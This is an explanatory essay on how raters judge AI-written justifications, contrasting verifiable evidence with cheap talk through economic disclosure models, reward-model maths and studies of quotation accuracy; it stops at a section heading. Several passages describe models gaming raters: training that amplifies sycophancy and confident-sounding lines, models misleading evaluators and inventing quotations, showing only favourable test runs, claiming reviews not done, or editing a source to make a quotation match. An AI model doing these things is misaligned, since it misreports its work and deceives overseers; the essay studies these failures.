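# Hard evidence versus cheap talk in AI-generated justifications

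## What a justification contains and what a rater can check

When an AI language model answers a question, it usually also gives a justification, meaning everything it offers in support of the answer. It may quote a document, cite a source, show a calculation, attach a test for code it has written, describe the work it did or state how sure it is. A reader can check some of these things and can only believe or doubt the others.

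Economists who study communication make a similar distinction. Hard evidence is a message that someone can send only if what it shows is true, because a check would expose a false one. Cheap talk is a message that someone can send freely, whether or not it is true. The distinction matters for AI because developers train models partly on people's judgments of their answers, and the judge often has little information besides the justification. This judge is usually called a "rater". *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a human or a second language model that sees a question and an answer, with or without the justification, and judges whether the answer is correct.

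### How ratings train a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train it further, using ratings in some rounds. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes training on examples that each contain a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response a person preferred. The model learns to produce the preferred kind more often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

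People cannot score every response in a training run of that second sort, so developers commonly train a reward model to do it, using human comparisons to teach it to predict which answers people would prefer. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built GopherCite this way in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Raters chose between two candidate answers, each with a supporting quotation. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices, then trained GopherCite against its predictions. Developers still pay people to compare answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material.

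This kind of training rewards approval, so being right helps a model only to the extent that raters can tell it is right. Other kinds of training at least partly avoid this problem by rewarding code that passes unit tests or proofs that a proof checker accepts. OpenAI lists both correctness and whether users like the answer among the things its reward signals are meant to capture. But many questions have no such test, so training on them has to rely on raters' opinions.

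### The model as sender, the rater as receiver

Game theorists describe communication between a sender, who has some information, and a receiver, who lacks it. The sender sends a message, and the receiver reads it and acts. Here the model is the sender and the rater is the receiver, who decides whether to approve the answer. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) builds a game of this kind with language models as both sender and receiver. In its insurance example, the sender files a medical claim that combines a lab test, which the insurer's model can verify, with a narrative about symptoms, which it cannot. The receiver can make only a limited number of checks and has to decide what to check.

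*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) models hard evidence as messages that must contain the truth. Each message is a set of possible states of the world, and in state $\theta$ the sender may use only sets that include $\theta$. So the seller of a car with 80,000 kilometres on the clock can give the exact figure, say "between 50,000 and 100,000", or keep quiet, but cannot say "under 50,000". With cheap talk, the sender can use any message in any state.

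Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that it doesn't generally work but that people should sometimes believe it. For example, a friend who texts which train she is on has no reason to lie. In formal models, how much a receiver can learn depends on how far the two parties' interests diverge. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) treats AI advice as cheap talk because the model writes after seeing the question and cannot commit beforehand to a policy that outsiders could verify.

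However, a language model can write a false quotation as easily as a true one, so strictly speaking, no text is hard evidence on its own. It becomes hard evidence when a person or program is ready to check it.

The word "sender" implies no intention. Training can fill justifications with whatever wins approval without any plan to deceive, and the standard mathematics shows how. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual reward model, in which the probability that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

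$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Ideal training then turns the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into one that produces each answer with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes. Now suppose two versions of an answer differ only in that one ends with "I am confident", and raters prefer that one 60% of the time. The reward gap comes to $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If the model wrote the line in half its answers before training, it writes it in 60% of them at $\beta = 1$ and in 88% at $\beta = 5$. Whether the answers are correct never enters the calculation.

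Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring response from larger and larger samples then raised agreement on those questions and lowered it on the rest. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, which nobody had intended, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to weaken the signal that had kept such behaviour in check.

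Justifications themselves show a hint of the same drift. Zhu and colleagues followed a small open model, Tulu 3.1-8B, through its training on grade-school maths problems. Among wrong answers that AI raters had accepted when they saw the answer alone, seeing the justification led raters to reject 72% before preference training and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that more fluent writing hides the errors, but part of the drop could also come from a change in which problems the model still got wrong.

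### A patch and six reasons to accept it

Take an invented case. A developer at a bank asks a model to repair a function that computes savings balances. Accounts with quarterly interest come out far too low, because the code divides the annual rate by 12 however often the account earns interest. The model's patch divides by the number of interest periods in a year and rounds the final balance to the cent. In support of the patch, the model offers:

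- a quotation from the function's documentation, "rate: the nominal annual rate, as a decimal";
- a citation, "rounding follows section 4.2 of the national standard on interest calculation";
- a test, which passes if €1,000 at 6% with quarterly interest grows to €1,126.49 in two years;
- a calculation, $1{,}000 \times (1 + 0.06/4)^8 = 1{,}126.49$;
- the statement "I reviewed the whole codebase and nothing else depends on the old behaviour";
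- the statement "I am confident that this fix is correct".

The costs below are guesses for a developer who has the bank's code open.

| Item | Check and cost | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Search the documentation for the words; under a minute | The words are there | Whether the documentation is current and other code really supplies a nominal rate |
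| Citation | Find the standard and read section 4.2; ten minutes, more behind a paywall | The section exists and deals with rounding | Whether the patch follows its rule, and whether the rule covers these accounts |
| Test | Run it on the old code and the new; two minutes | The new code gives €1,126.49 for this input and the old code doesn't | Every other input, and whether €1,126.49 is the right balance |
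| Calculation | Use a calculator; under a minute | The arithmetic is right | Whether the formula fits the account |
| "I reviewed the whole codebase" | Read the log of the model's session, if there is one; perhaps an hour | The model opened the files | Whether it would have noticed a problem in them |
| "I am confident" | None for a single answer | Nothing | Everything |

If the documentation is right, the quotation is useful because it rules out the possibility that 6% is an effective annual rate. Banks also state rates this way, and an effective rate already includes the interest on interest. If 6% were an effective rate, the balance after two years would be €1,123.60, and dividing by four would be a mistake. The test is also a decent one, because the old code returns €1,040.71 and fails it. Many other tests would pass both before and after the repair, so passing them would be no evidence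 that the repair worked.

Suppose the developer opens the standard and finds that section 4.2 requires a bank to round the interest every time it credits the account, with half a cent rounded up. The balance then goes to €1,015.00, €1,030.23, €1,045.68 and so on, ending at €1,126.50. The patch, which rounds once at the end, is a cent short. It is wrong even though the quotation was genuine, section 4.2 does deal with rounding, the test passed and the arithmetic was correct. The test and the calculation both came from the same formula, so they shared its error and were not independent confirmations.

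The two closing statements need different checks. A developer who doubts the review can search the codebase for every place that calls the function. That would settle whether anything else depends on the old behaviour, but not whether the model had looked. The developer would have redone the work, with at most a suggestion from the model of where to look. To check "I am confident", someone could collect hundreds of such statements and count how often the answers were right. The count would be informative about the model, but much less so about this patch.

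### Genuineness, content and bearing

The missing cent comes from treating three separate questions as one. A rater has to ask whether the item is genuine, whether its content matches what the model claims for it, and whether it bears on the answer. The citation of section 4.2 is genuine, but its content doesn't match the claim, because the section's rule differs from the one in the patch. If the patch had followed the section exactly but the standard had covered only mortgages, the citation would have been genuine and accurate but irrelevant to a savings account.

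GopherCite shows how a rating scheme can divide these questions up. Menick and colleagues could force the software to copy quotations word for word from the retrieved page, so raters didn't have to check whether they were genuine. Raters then judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, where "supported" meant that the evidence had to convince them the whole answer was true. This standard is demanding, but it combines content and bearing in one judgment, so if two raters disagreed, it wouldn't be clear which of the two they disagreed about.

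An item can pass on all three counts and the answer can still be false, because the source may be mistaken. Menick and colleagues found this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw confident wrong answers, and concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They also point out that their method does not ensure that the quotation is the reason the model gave its answer.

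### The same text for a different rater

The effort listed in the table assumes that the bank's own developer is doing the checking. A contractor who sees only the reply's text on a rating website could not check the quotation, the test or the review. The calculation would still be hard evidence, because it includes everything needed to check it.

A dispute over one experiment shows how much access to the source material matters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training on human feedback made a model's errors harder to catch. People given three to ten minutes per answer approved wrong answers more often, with increases of 24.1% on questions about a long story and 18.3% on programming tasks. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll then examined the code. They report in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans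 via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model for the story questions never saw the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. The model being trained saw so little of the story that some 86–88% of the questions had no determinable answer, and it learned to make up quotations and facts instead.

When the three gave both models the full story, along with a newer base model and some smaller repairs, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but cut the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They re-ran only one setting, without human raters, and they accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the original percentages are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary feedback training. The re-run is better evidence for the narrower claim that a judge who cannot read the source has trouble training a model to answer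 correctly about it.

What a rater can check also depends on skill. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that raters who cannot follow a model may mark down correct answers, or mark up wrong ones that look convincing. Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. With 152 judgments per condition, a drop that small could be chance. Three AI raters with no room to work out the problem improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when given the justification. The justifications added little that the students couldn't establish for themselves, but supplied most of the information the AI raters had to judge by.

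Time also limits what a rater can check. A rater who reviews 50 replies an hour has 72 seconds for each. Of the checks on the bank's patch, only the word search and the calculator check can be done in that time, and neither would reveal the missing cent.

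## Cheap talk and disclosure: what each model predicts

How much a rater should learn from a justification depends on whether the same justification could have accompanied a wrong answer. Economists have modeled both extremes: cheap talk, where the sender can lie freely, and disclosure, where the sender can withhold hard evidence but cannot fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory of direct communication into these two groups and studies the cases between them, where the sender can lie but incurs a penalty.

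This section uses one example for all the models. A rater reads answers to hard questions. 60% of the answers are correct, but the rater can't tell which ones from the answers alone. The rater gains 1 point for approving a correct answer, loses 3 for approving a wrong one, and scores nothing for rejecting. The rater therefore approves an answer if its probability $p$ of being correct satisfies $p \ge 3(1-p)$, which means $p \ge 0.75$. So 0.75 is the rater's approval threshold. The sender knows whether its answer is correct and gains from approval either way. A real language model often doesn't know whether it is right, so the example overstates how much there is to communicate.

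The predictions below describe an equilibrium, in which the rater's belief about each message matches how often answers with that message are correct, and the sender can't win more approval by changing its message. Training on approval pushes towards the second condition, because it makes whatever wording wins approval more common. The first condition depends on raters updating their beliefs as the messages change.

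### When talk is all there is

The standard model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender observes a number and sends a message about it, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and repaired the proof.)

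Suppose a builder knows how many days a job will take, and every length from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The client wants to book exactly the right number of days, but the builder wants ten more. Both mind a gap in either direction equally, and mind large gaps disproportionately. The builder can't credibly name a number, because if the client believed it, the builder would add ten. But the builder can credibly say "small job" or "big job" if the line between them falls at 30 days. The client then books the average for each, 15 days or 65. For a job of exactly 30 days, the builder wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. For a shorter job the builder prefers 15, and for a longer one 65, so the builder has no reason to lie.

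If the builder wants only two extra days, up to five ranges are possible. If the builder wants 25 extra days, the cutoff between small and big falls to zero and the client learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that, under some further assumptions, communication is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

The rater's situation is worse than the client's, because the sender gains from approval regardless of whether the answer is correct. There is no equivalent of the short job for which the builder prefers the modest booking. In fact, no message can win approval at all. To see why, suppose that "I have checked this carefully" did win it. Every sender would then use that line, or another that worked equally well, with correct and wrong answers alike. So every answer would arrive with a message that wins approval, which requires each of those messages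 to signal a probability of at least 0.75. But the probabilities have to average out to the share of answers that are correct:

$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{correct}\mid m) = 0.6$$

Numbers that are all at least 0.75 can't average 0.6, so the supposition was false. The same argument holds if the rater approves a message only some of the time, because senders would all choose the messages with the best odds of approval, and the average would again be too high.

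The rater therefore rejects every answer, including the 60 in every hundred that are correct, and scores zero. If 90% of answers were correct, the rater would approve them all and score $90 - 3 \times 10 = 60$ points per hundred. The wording of the justification does not change the verdict in either case.

This result is stark because only approval matters to the sender. A sender that lost more from an approved error than it gained from approval would have no reason to present a wrong answer as right, so the rater could believe its claims.

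### When every correct answer has proof

Now suppose every correct answer has a proof that the rater can check without effort, and no wrong answer can have one. The sender may leave the proof out. An answer without a proof is correct with probability at most 0.6, and only if no sender ever attaches a proof. The rater therefore rejects unsupported answers whatever other senders do. A sender with a correct answer does better to attach the proof, so the rater approves exactly the correct answers and scores 60 points per hundred.

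Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much more general versions. As in the earlier used-car example, both define a truthful message as a set of possible states that must include the true one. A seller can be as vague as he likes, and can even name the set of all possible states, which amounts to silence.

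Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects this reasoning does best to reveal the number. Economists call this unraveling. The sellers with the fullest boxes have a reason to separate themselves from the rest, then the next fullest do, and so on until only sellers with empty boxes stay silent.

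In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one but can't misreport any, and his commission rises with the quantity the buyer orders. Milgrom's proof uses averaging, as the argument about cheap talk does. The salesman could always disclose everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full data would. But in equilibrium the buyer's estimates are right on average, so they can't be too high in some cases unless they are too low in others. Since they are never too low, they must be exactly what full disclosure would have produced.

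Both sellers are honest because the buyer is suspicious, not by temperament. Grossman points out that the buyer needs no past experience with a seller to be suspicious, only an understanding of what the seller stands to gain. But suspicion leads to honesty only if somebody can verify the seller's statements. Grossman contrasts a doctor's medical school and class standing, which a patient can look up, with the claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor, which is too vague to verify. A model's statement "I am confident that this fix is correct" is also too vague to verify.

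Grossman shows that when nobody can verify quality in advance, a warranty can replace disclosure if failure is easy to observe later. Buyers who see less than a full warranty infer that the seller is trying to sell a poor product. The sender in the rater example offers no warranty, so it can establish quality only through proof.

### When some correct answers have no proof

An honest sender sometimes has no evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers might withhold information whose release would not hurt their firm's earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) summarises the best-known version of Dye's model, in which the manager may have no evidence, and a manager who has some can pretend to have none.

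Suppose that only half of the correct answers have proof. Of every hundred answers, 30 are correct with proof, 30 are correct without it and 40 are wrong. An answer without proof then has a $30/70$ chance of being correct, about 0.43. The rater rejects all such answers, which is the right decision but discards half of the correct ones.

Now suppose 90% of answers are correct, and half of the correct ones again come with proof. Of 100 answers, 45 are correct with proof, 45 are correct without proof and 10 are wrong. An answer without proof is correct with probability $45/55$, about 0.82, so the rater approves it. The rater also approves the 10 wrong answers, because they look the same as the 45 correct ones without proof.

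In general, if a share $p$ of answers is correct and a share $q$ of those has proof,

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no proof attached}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

The table applies this formula on the assumption that senders attach proof whenever they have it.

| Share of answers correct | Share of correct answers with proof | Chance that an unsupported answer is correct | Verdict on unsupported answers | Approved per 100 | Rater's points per 100 |
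|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 0.60 | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | half | 0.43 | Reject | 30 correct | 30 |
| 60% | all | 0 | Reject | 60 correct | 60 |
| 90% | none | 0.90 | Approve | 90 correct, 10 wrong | 60 |
| 90% | half | 0.82 | Approve | 90 correct, 10 wrong | 60 |
| 90% | four fifths | 0.64 | Reject | 72 correct | 72 |
| 90% | all | 0 | Reject | 90 correct | 90 |

When 60% of answers are correct, every additional proof helps the rater. When 90% are correct, proof doesn't help the rater until more than two thirds of correct answers have it, because up to that point the rater approves every answer anyway. Beyond that point, the rater rejects all answers without proof, including correct ones. For example, if four fifths of correct answers have proof, the rater rejects 18 correct answers per hundred answers to avoid approving 10 wrong ones. The rater still benefits, because approving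 a wrong answer loses 3 points.

A rater can't interpret a missing proof without some idea of how often proof is available for that kind of question. A repair to a function that computes balances ought to come with a test. Advice on how to organise a codebase usually can't, so the lack of a test is little evidence that the advice is bad. If raters reject every unsupported answer during training, a model gets more reward for answers it can prove than for equally good ones it can't, and its answers would probably drift towards whatever is easy to prove.

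Jiang looks at a harder version of the problem, in which the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has. A new hedge fund trades privately for some time before it opens to outside investors. It then shows them its recent returns, but they can't tell when it began trading, so the manager can cut off a bad start. In equilibrium, managers still leave in some of the bad early weeks, because investors give some credit for a longer record, which a manager who had traded for less time couldn't produce. A developer who reads the log of a coding model's test runs may face the same doubt if the log could have started after the last failure.

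### What unraveling needs

Unraveling requires a sender who can disclose evidence easily and a receiver who knows what evidence the sender has and is sceptical enough to hold silence against the sender. Milgrom acknowledges that the knowledge condition is demanding, since the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A rater who runs an attached test learns that it passes, but not how many failing tests the model left out.

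Milgrom also analyses limited attention, which creates a similar difficulty. If the buyer can take in only $k$ pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the $k$ most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that everything left out is no better than the least favourable item he was shown. But what he can infer from the reported items depends on how many the salesman had to choose from.

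Selection can leave genuine evidence almost worthless. Suppose that 60% of patches are correct, that a correct patch passes every test, and that a wrong one passes each test independently with probability one half. If the rater picks three tests in advance and the patch passes them all, the probability that it is correct rises to 0.92. If the model instead runs ten tests and shows the rater three passes, the probability rises only to 0.61, because a wrong patch passes at least three of the ten tests 95% of the time. The passes are genuine in both cases, but a rater who doesn't know about the other seven tests will be far too confident.

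*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats missing evidence as an infinite disclosure cost. It also shows that a positive cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure.

In the rater example, suppose again that every correct answer has proof, but that attaching it takes the sender a little effort. When 60% of answers are correct, the rater rejects unsupported ones whether or not proof is expected, so a sender with a correct answer attaches proof as long as approval is worth the effort. When 90% are correct, there are two stable outcomes. In the first, nobody attaches proof, the rater approves everything, and nobody has a reason to start. In the second, the rater expects proof and rejects answers without it, so senders with correct answers attach it. A rating guideline that requires proof could move raters and models from the first outcome to the second without making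 proof any easier to attach.

Certification fees have a different effect when the sender first has to gather the evidence. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, study a sender who decides how much to investigate and then whether to pay a third party to certify the result. When the receiver can't observe the investigation, a small certification fee never hurts the receiver and can help. If certification is free, the sender learns nothing and has that certified. The sender also learns nothing if the fee is too high. These results depend on details of the model, including a receiver who responds to every small change in belief, so they are a weak basis for charging AI models for citations.

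Scepticism is the condition that depends most on the rater. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists naive receivers among the known obstacles to unraveling and cites Jin, Luca and Martin (2021). In their laboratory games, senders disclosed good news but often withheld worse news, and receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

Too little suspicion can lower a rater's score. Suppose 80% of answers are correct and half of the correct ones come with proof. An answer without proof is then correct with probability $40/60$, about 0.67, and the rater should reject it. A naive rater ignores the missing proof, still puts the probability at 0.8, and approves the answer. Per hundred answers, the naive rater scores 20 points, while a sceptical rater who rejects answers without proof scores 40.

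### Evidence that is true but vague

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* explains why even a sceptical rater with free access to proof can do badly if the only choice is to approve or reject. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, a seller with slightly better news gets a slightly higher price or larger order. But with a yes-or-no decision, a sender whose answer already wins approval gains nothing from proving more.

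In the earlier case, where 60 of every hundred patches are correct, suppose 20 of the wrong ones pass the project's test suite but fail in a case it doesn't cover, and the other 20 fail the suite. The bank's patch, which is a cent short after two years, is one of the wrong patches that pass. "This patch passes the test suite" is hard evidence because it can't be truthfully said of a patch that fails the suite. It can be truthfully said of 80 patches, of which 60, or exactly 75%, are correct, and the rater approves all 80.

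The sender now gets 80 of every 100 patches approved, against 60 when every correct patch came with a complete proof. The rater scores $60 - 3 \times 20 = 0$, no better than under cheap talk, although every statement was true and the rater drew the right conclusion from each. No sender could get more than 80 approved, because the rater approves a batch only if at least 75% of its patches are correct, so a batch with 60 correct patches can include at most 20 wrong ones.

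*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* proves that this is general. When the receiver has two actions and the possible states vary continuously, there is an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as if it could have committed in advance to a rule for what to reveal. This can fail when there are only a few possible states. In the paper's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor would like to convict all the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent. But if "guilty" and "innocent" are the only states, nothing distinguishes those three sevenths from the other innocent defendants, so the prosecutor would use the damning message against all of them and the judge would stop believing it. In the patch example, the test suite provides the needed distinction by separating near misses from patches that fail outright.

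Finer ratings would help. If the rater scored each patch by its chance of being correct, a patch that passed the suite would get 75 and one with a complete proof would get 100. Correct patches would then come with complete proofs, so the patches that only passed the suite would be near misses and score zero. Comparisons between pairs of answers, which developers commonly use to train reward models, should work somewhat like scores, because a complete proof ought to beat a passing test suite.

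A rater limited to yes or no could also insist on complete proof and treat anything less as a sign of a near miss. This is also an equilibrium, so the theory allows both the rater's best and worst outcomes. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, argue that some sceptical readings of silence are implausible. In their example, an incumbent politician knows which of two challengers would suit the country better and can reveal it or keep quiet. Voters would re-elect the incumbent if they learned nothing. They can get the incumbent to reveal the answer only by treating silence as a sign that one particular challenger is better, although the incumbent has the same reason to keep quiet whichever challenger it is. Insisting on complete proof seems easier to defend, since only near misses need vagueness to be accepted.

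*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) provides a further argument for insisting on conclusive evidence when the sender decides what to find out. In its model, the receiver does best when the sender can prove only conclusive good news. A sender that can win approval with partial evidence has a reason to stop investigating once it has just enough. Requiring conclusive evidence gives it a reason to find out everything. The drawback is that many questions have no conclusive proof, and for those this standard rejects correct answers along with wrong ones.

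### Messages with a hard part and a soft part

Most justifications contain both kinds of message. The bank's patch came with a claim to have reviewed the whole codebase and a quotation that the developer could find in under a minute. *Communication via hard and soft information* (Dasgupta, 2023) is one economics paper that studies this combination. A rater has to decide whether a genuine quotation is a reason to believe the claim about the review.

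It is a reason only if genuine quotations are more common when the model has done the review. Suppose the model claims a review with every patch but carries one out for half of them. If software copies the quotations from the documentation, they might be genuine 95% of the time with or without a review. Finding the words then leaves the probability of a review at 0.5. Suppose instead that the model writes quotations from memory when it hasn't opened the files, and gets them right only 30% of the time. Then

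$$P(\text{reviewed}\mid\text{genuine}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.30} = 0.76$$

All of that increase comes from the quotation. Every patch includes the sentence claiming a review, so the rater would still arrive at 0.76 without that sentence.

The correlation may also not last. If raters reward patches that combine a genuine quotation with a claimed review, a model can earn the reward by looking up one line of documentation and skipping the review. Genuine quotations then become as common without a review as with one, and the probability that a review took place falls back to 0.5. Raters who still trust the combination would be wrong about half of the reviews they believe in.

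*A Theory of Hard and Soft Information*, by Bertomeu and Marinovic, models company reporting in which firms can issue verified figures (hard information) alongside forecasts and press releases (soft information). Soft statements are sometimes as informative as hard ones, and they are more credible when the news is bad. By that reasoning, an AI model's remark that it did not test accounts with monthly interest is more credible than its claim to have reviewed everything. But firms are more likely to misreport soft information when they issue it together with hard information, so a verified figure is a poor reason to trust the forecast that accompanies it.

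## Quotations matched against their source

A model's quotation is hard evidence only if a person or program is ready to check it against the source. A computer can search even a long document for the quoted sentence in a fraction of a second.

### How often models misquote

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) gives some support for the view that the check is unnecessary when the source is in the model's prompt. The strongest models of the time mostly quoted reliably from the document, though they did worse on one of the five datasets, possibly because its documents were long.

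Newer results are less reassuring. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that lists parents' concerns about a child, each with a quotation from the interview. About 95% of the quotations from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick matched the transcript exactly, compared with 46.9% from GPT-5.4 and 40.6% from Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. Ignoring punctuation raised both of the lower figures to only 59.4%. The test used just ten transcripts, and the prompt asked for the parent's own words without requiring an exact copy. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview may therefore have been tidying up speech rather than failing to copy it, but a reader can't tell which from the quotation.

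Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to find a passage in a document and reproduce it exactly. Three small open models succeeded about 52% of the time on average across contracts, scientific articles, code and random keys. On contract clauses, even the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded only 56% of the time. In one case, a model copying a long key changed a capital P to lowercase but got the surrounding characters right. In another, a model that should have copied a whole laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence.

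The altered key is a false quotation, while the shortened procedure uses the source's own words but leaves out a sentence. Zhang and colleagues count both as failures, so their scores overstate how often models invent wording. The omission still matters to a rater because the missing sentence described the control cells.

### Three ways to guarantee the wording

The simplest method is to let the model write freely and check its quotations against the source afterwards. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models argue about short stories and put every quotation between special tags. A program then searched the story for the quoted words and replaced the tags with new ones, which marked the quotation as verified if the words were found and unverified if they weren't. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and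 unverified ones in yellow.

A stricter method prevents the model from writing a false quotation. GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built in 2022, wrote each response as a claim, a document title and a quotation, with reserved symbols marking the start and end of each part. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates. GopherCite could choose any token while writing the claim, but once it opened the quotation, the software ruled out every token that would not continue an unbroken passage in the retrieved documents. If the only matching passage read "the domestic goat came from western Asia" and the model had copied as far as "western", it could write "Asia" or end the quotation, but not write "Europe".

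Menick and colleagues found that without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after a short round of fine-tuning. Their implementation of the constraint was a prototype with gaps, so during reinforcement learning they also subtracted points for quotations that didn't match the source, wrong titles and very short quotations.

In the third method, software rather than the model copies the quoted text. Anthropic offers developers a feature that splits their documents into sentences and has the model point to the ones that support its claims. Software then extracts those sentences. *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature, guarantees that the pointers are valid and states that all the company's active models support the feature. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing the idea earlier, under the name "Deterministic Quoting",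 and notes that building such a system used to take elaborate prompts and code.

None of these methods finds the right passage. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that limited a model's output to text from the source. It didn't improve the model's average score because it didn't determine where the requested passage should start and stop. The score was zero on contracts, where the model had to put the clauses inside a data format. A trained add-on that also learned when to stop raised the average from 52% to 70%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task reached 91%, and the two together reached 95%.

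The comparison can be more or less strict. Khan and colleagues ignored capitals and punctuation, so a quotation still matches if a debater drops a comma, but a question from the story can also pass as a statement. Searching for a fragment has a worse weakness, because "safe for children" matches a page that reads "not safe for children". Requiring a minimum length makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The model must also be unable to edit the source. Otherwise, a coding agent could add a sentence to the documentation and then quote it, and the quotation would match.

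### Genuine quotations that don't help

GopherCite's raters judged separately whether an answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and some answers passed only one of these tests. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that says so. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain anything. When asked for the date of a rugby match in a poem, GopherCite gave a plausible answer, a day in March 1977, but the answer was unsupported because the lines it quoted mention no date.

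In one comparison, Menick and colleagues isolated the effect of choosing a good quotation. They took the correct answers to 115 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and paired them with different text from the relevant Wikipedia article. The table gives the share of pairs that raters found both plausible and supported.

| Text quoted with the correct answer | Plausible and supported |
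|---|---|
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in vocabulary to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| The passage that human annotators had chosen | 83.5% |

All the quotations were genuine and all the answers came from the dataset, so the differences between the four rows come from what the quotations contributed. A rater who gave credit for any verified quotation would have treated the rows alike.

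GopherCite itself scored 80% on the same questions. On ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, it scored 67%. The system drafted up to 64 answers to each question and used its reward model to choose one. It could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model gave even the best draft a low score. When it declined about a third of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5.

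Declining some questions can help the earlier rater, who gains 1 point for approving a correct answer and loses 3 for approving a wrong one. Suppose for now that every good answer is correct and every other answer is wrong. If GopherCite attempts all of 100 ELI5 questions, a rater who approves everything scores $67 - 3 \times 33 = -32$ points and would do better to reject everything. If it attempts only 70, it withholds 19 bad answers along with 11 good ones, and the same rater scores $56 - 3 \times 14 = 14$.

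That supposition fails badly on some questions. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. Other raters compared the answers, without their quotations, to trusted answers and found only 22.4% truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

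TruthfulQA is designed to provoke such errors, so the 22.4% figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions. But the cause that Menick and colleagues identify also applies outside the benchmark. Few people write pages to explain that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a system that must quote something can find the slogan to support the false answer but nothing to support the true one. In the disclosure model's terms, some correct answers have no proof, and here some wrong ones also have something that looks like proof. Ordinary negative claims are hard to support for the same reason, since no short quotation can show, for example, that no US president was ever an AI researcher.

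### A label works only if the judge uses it

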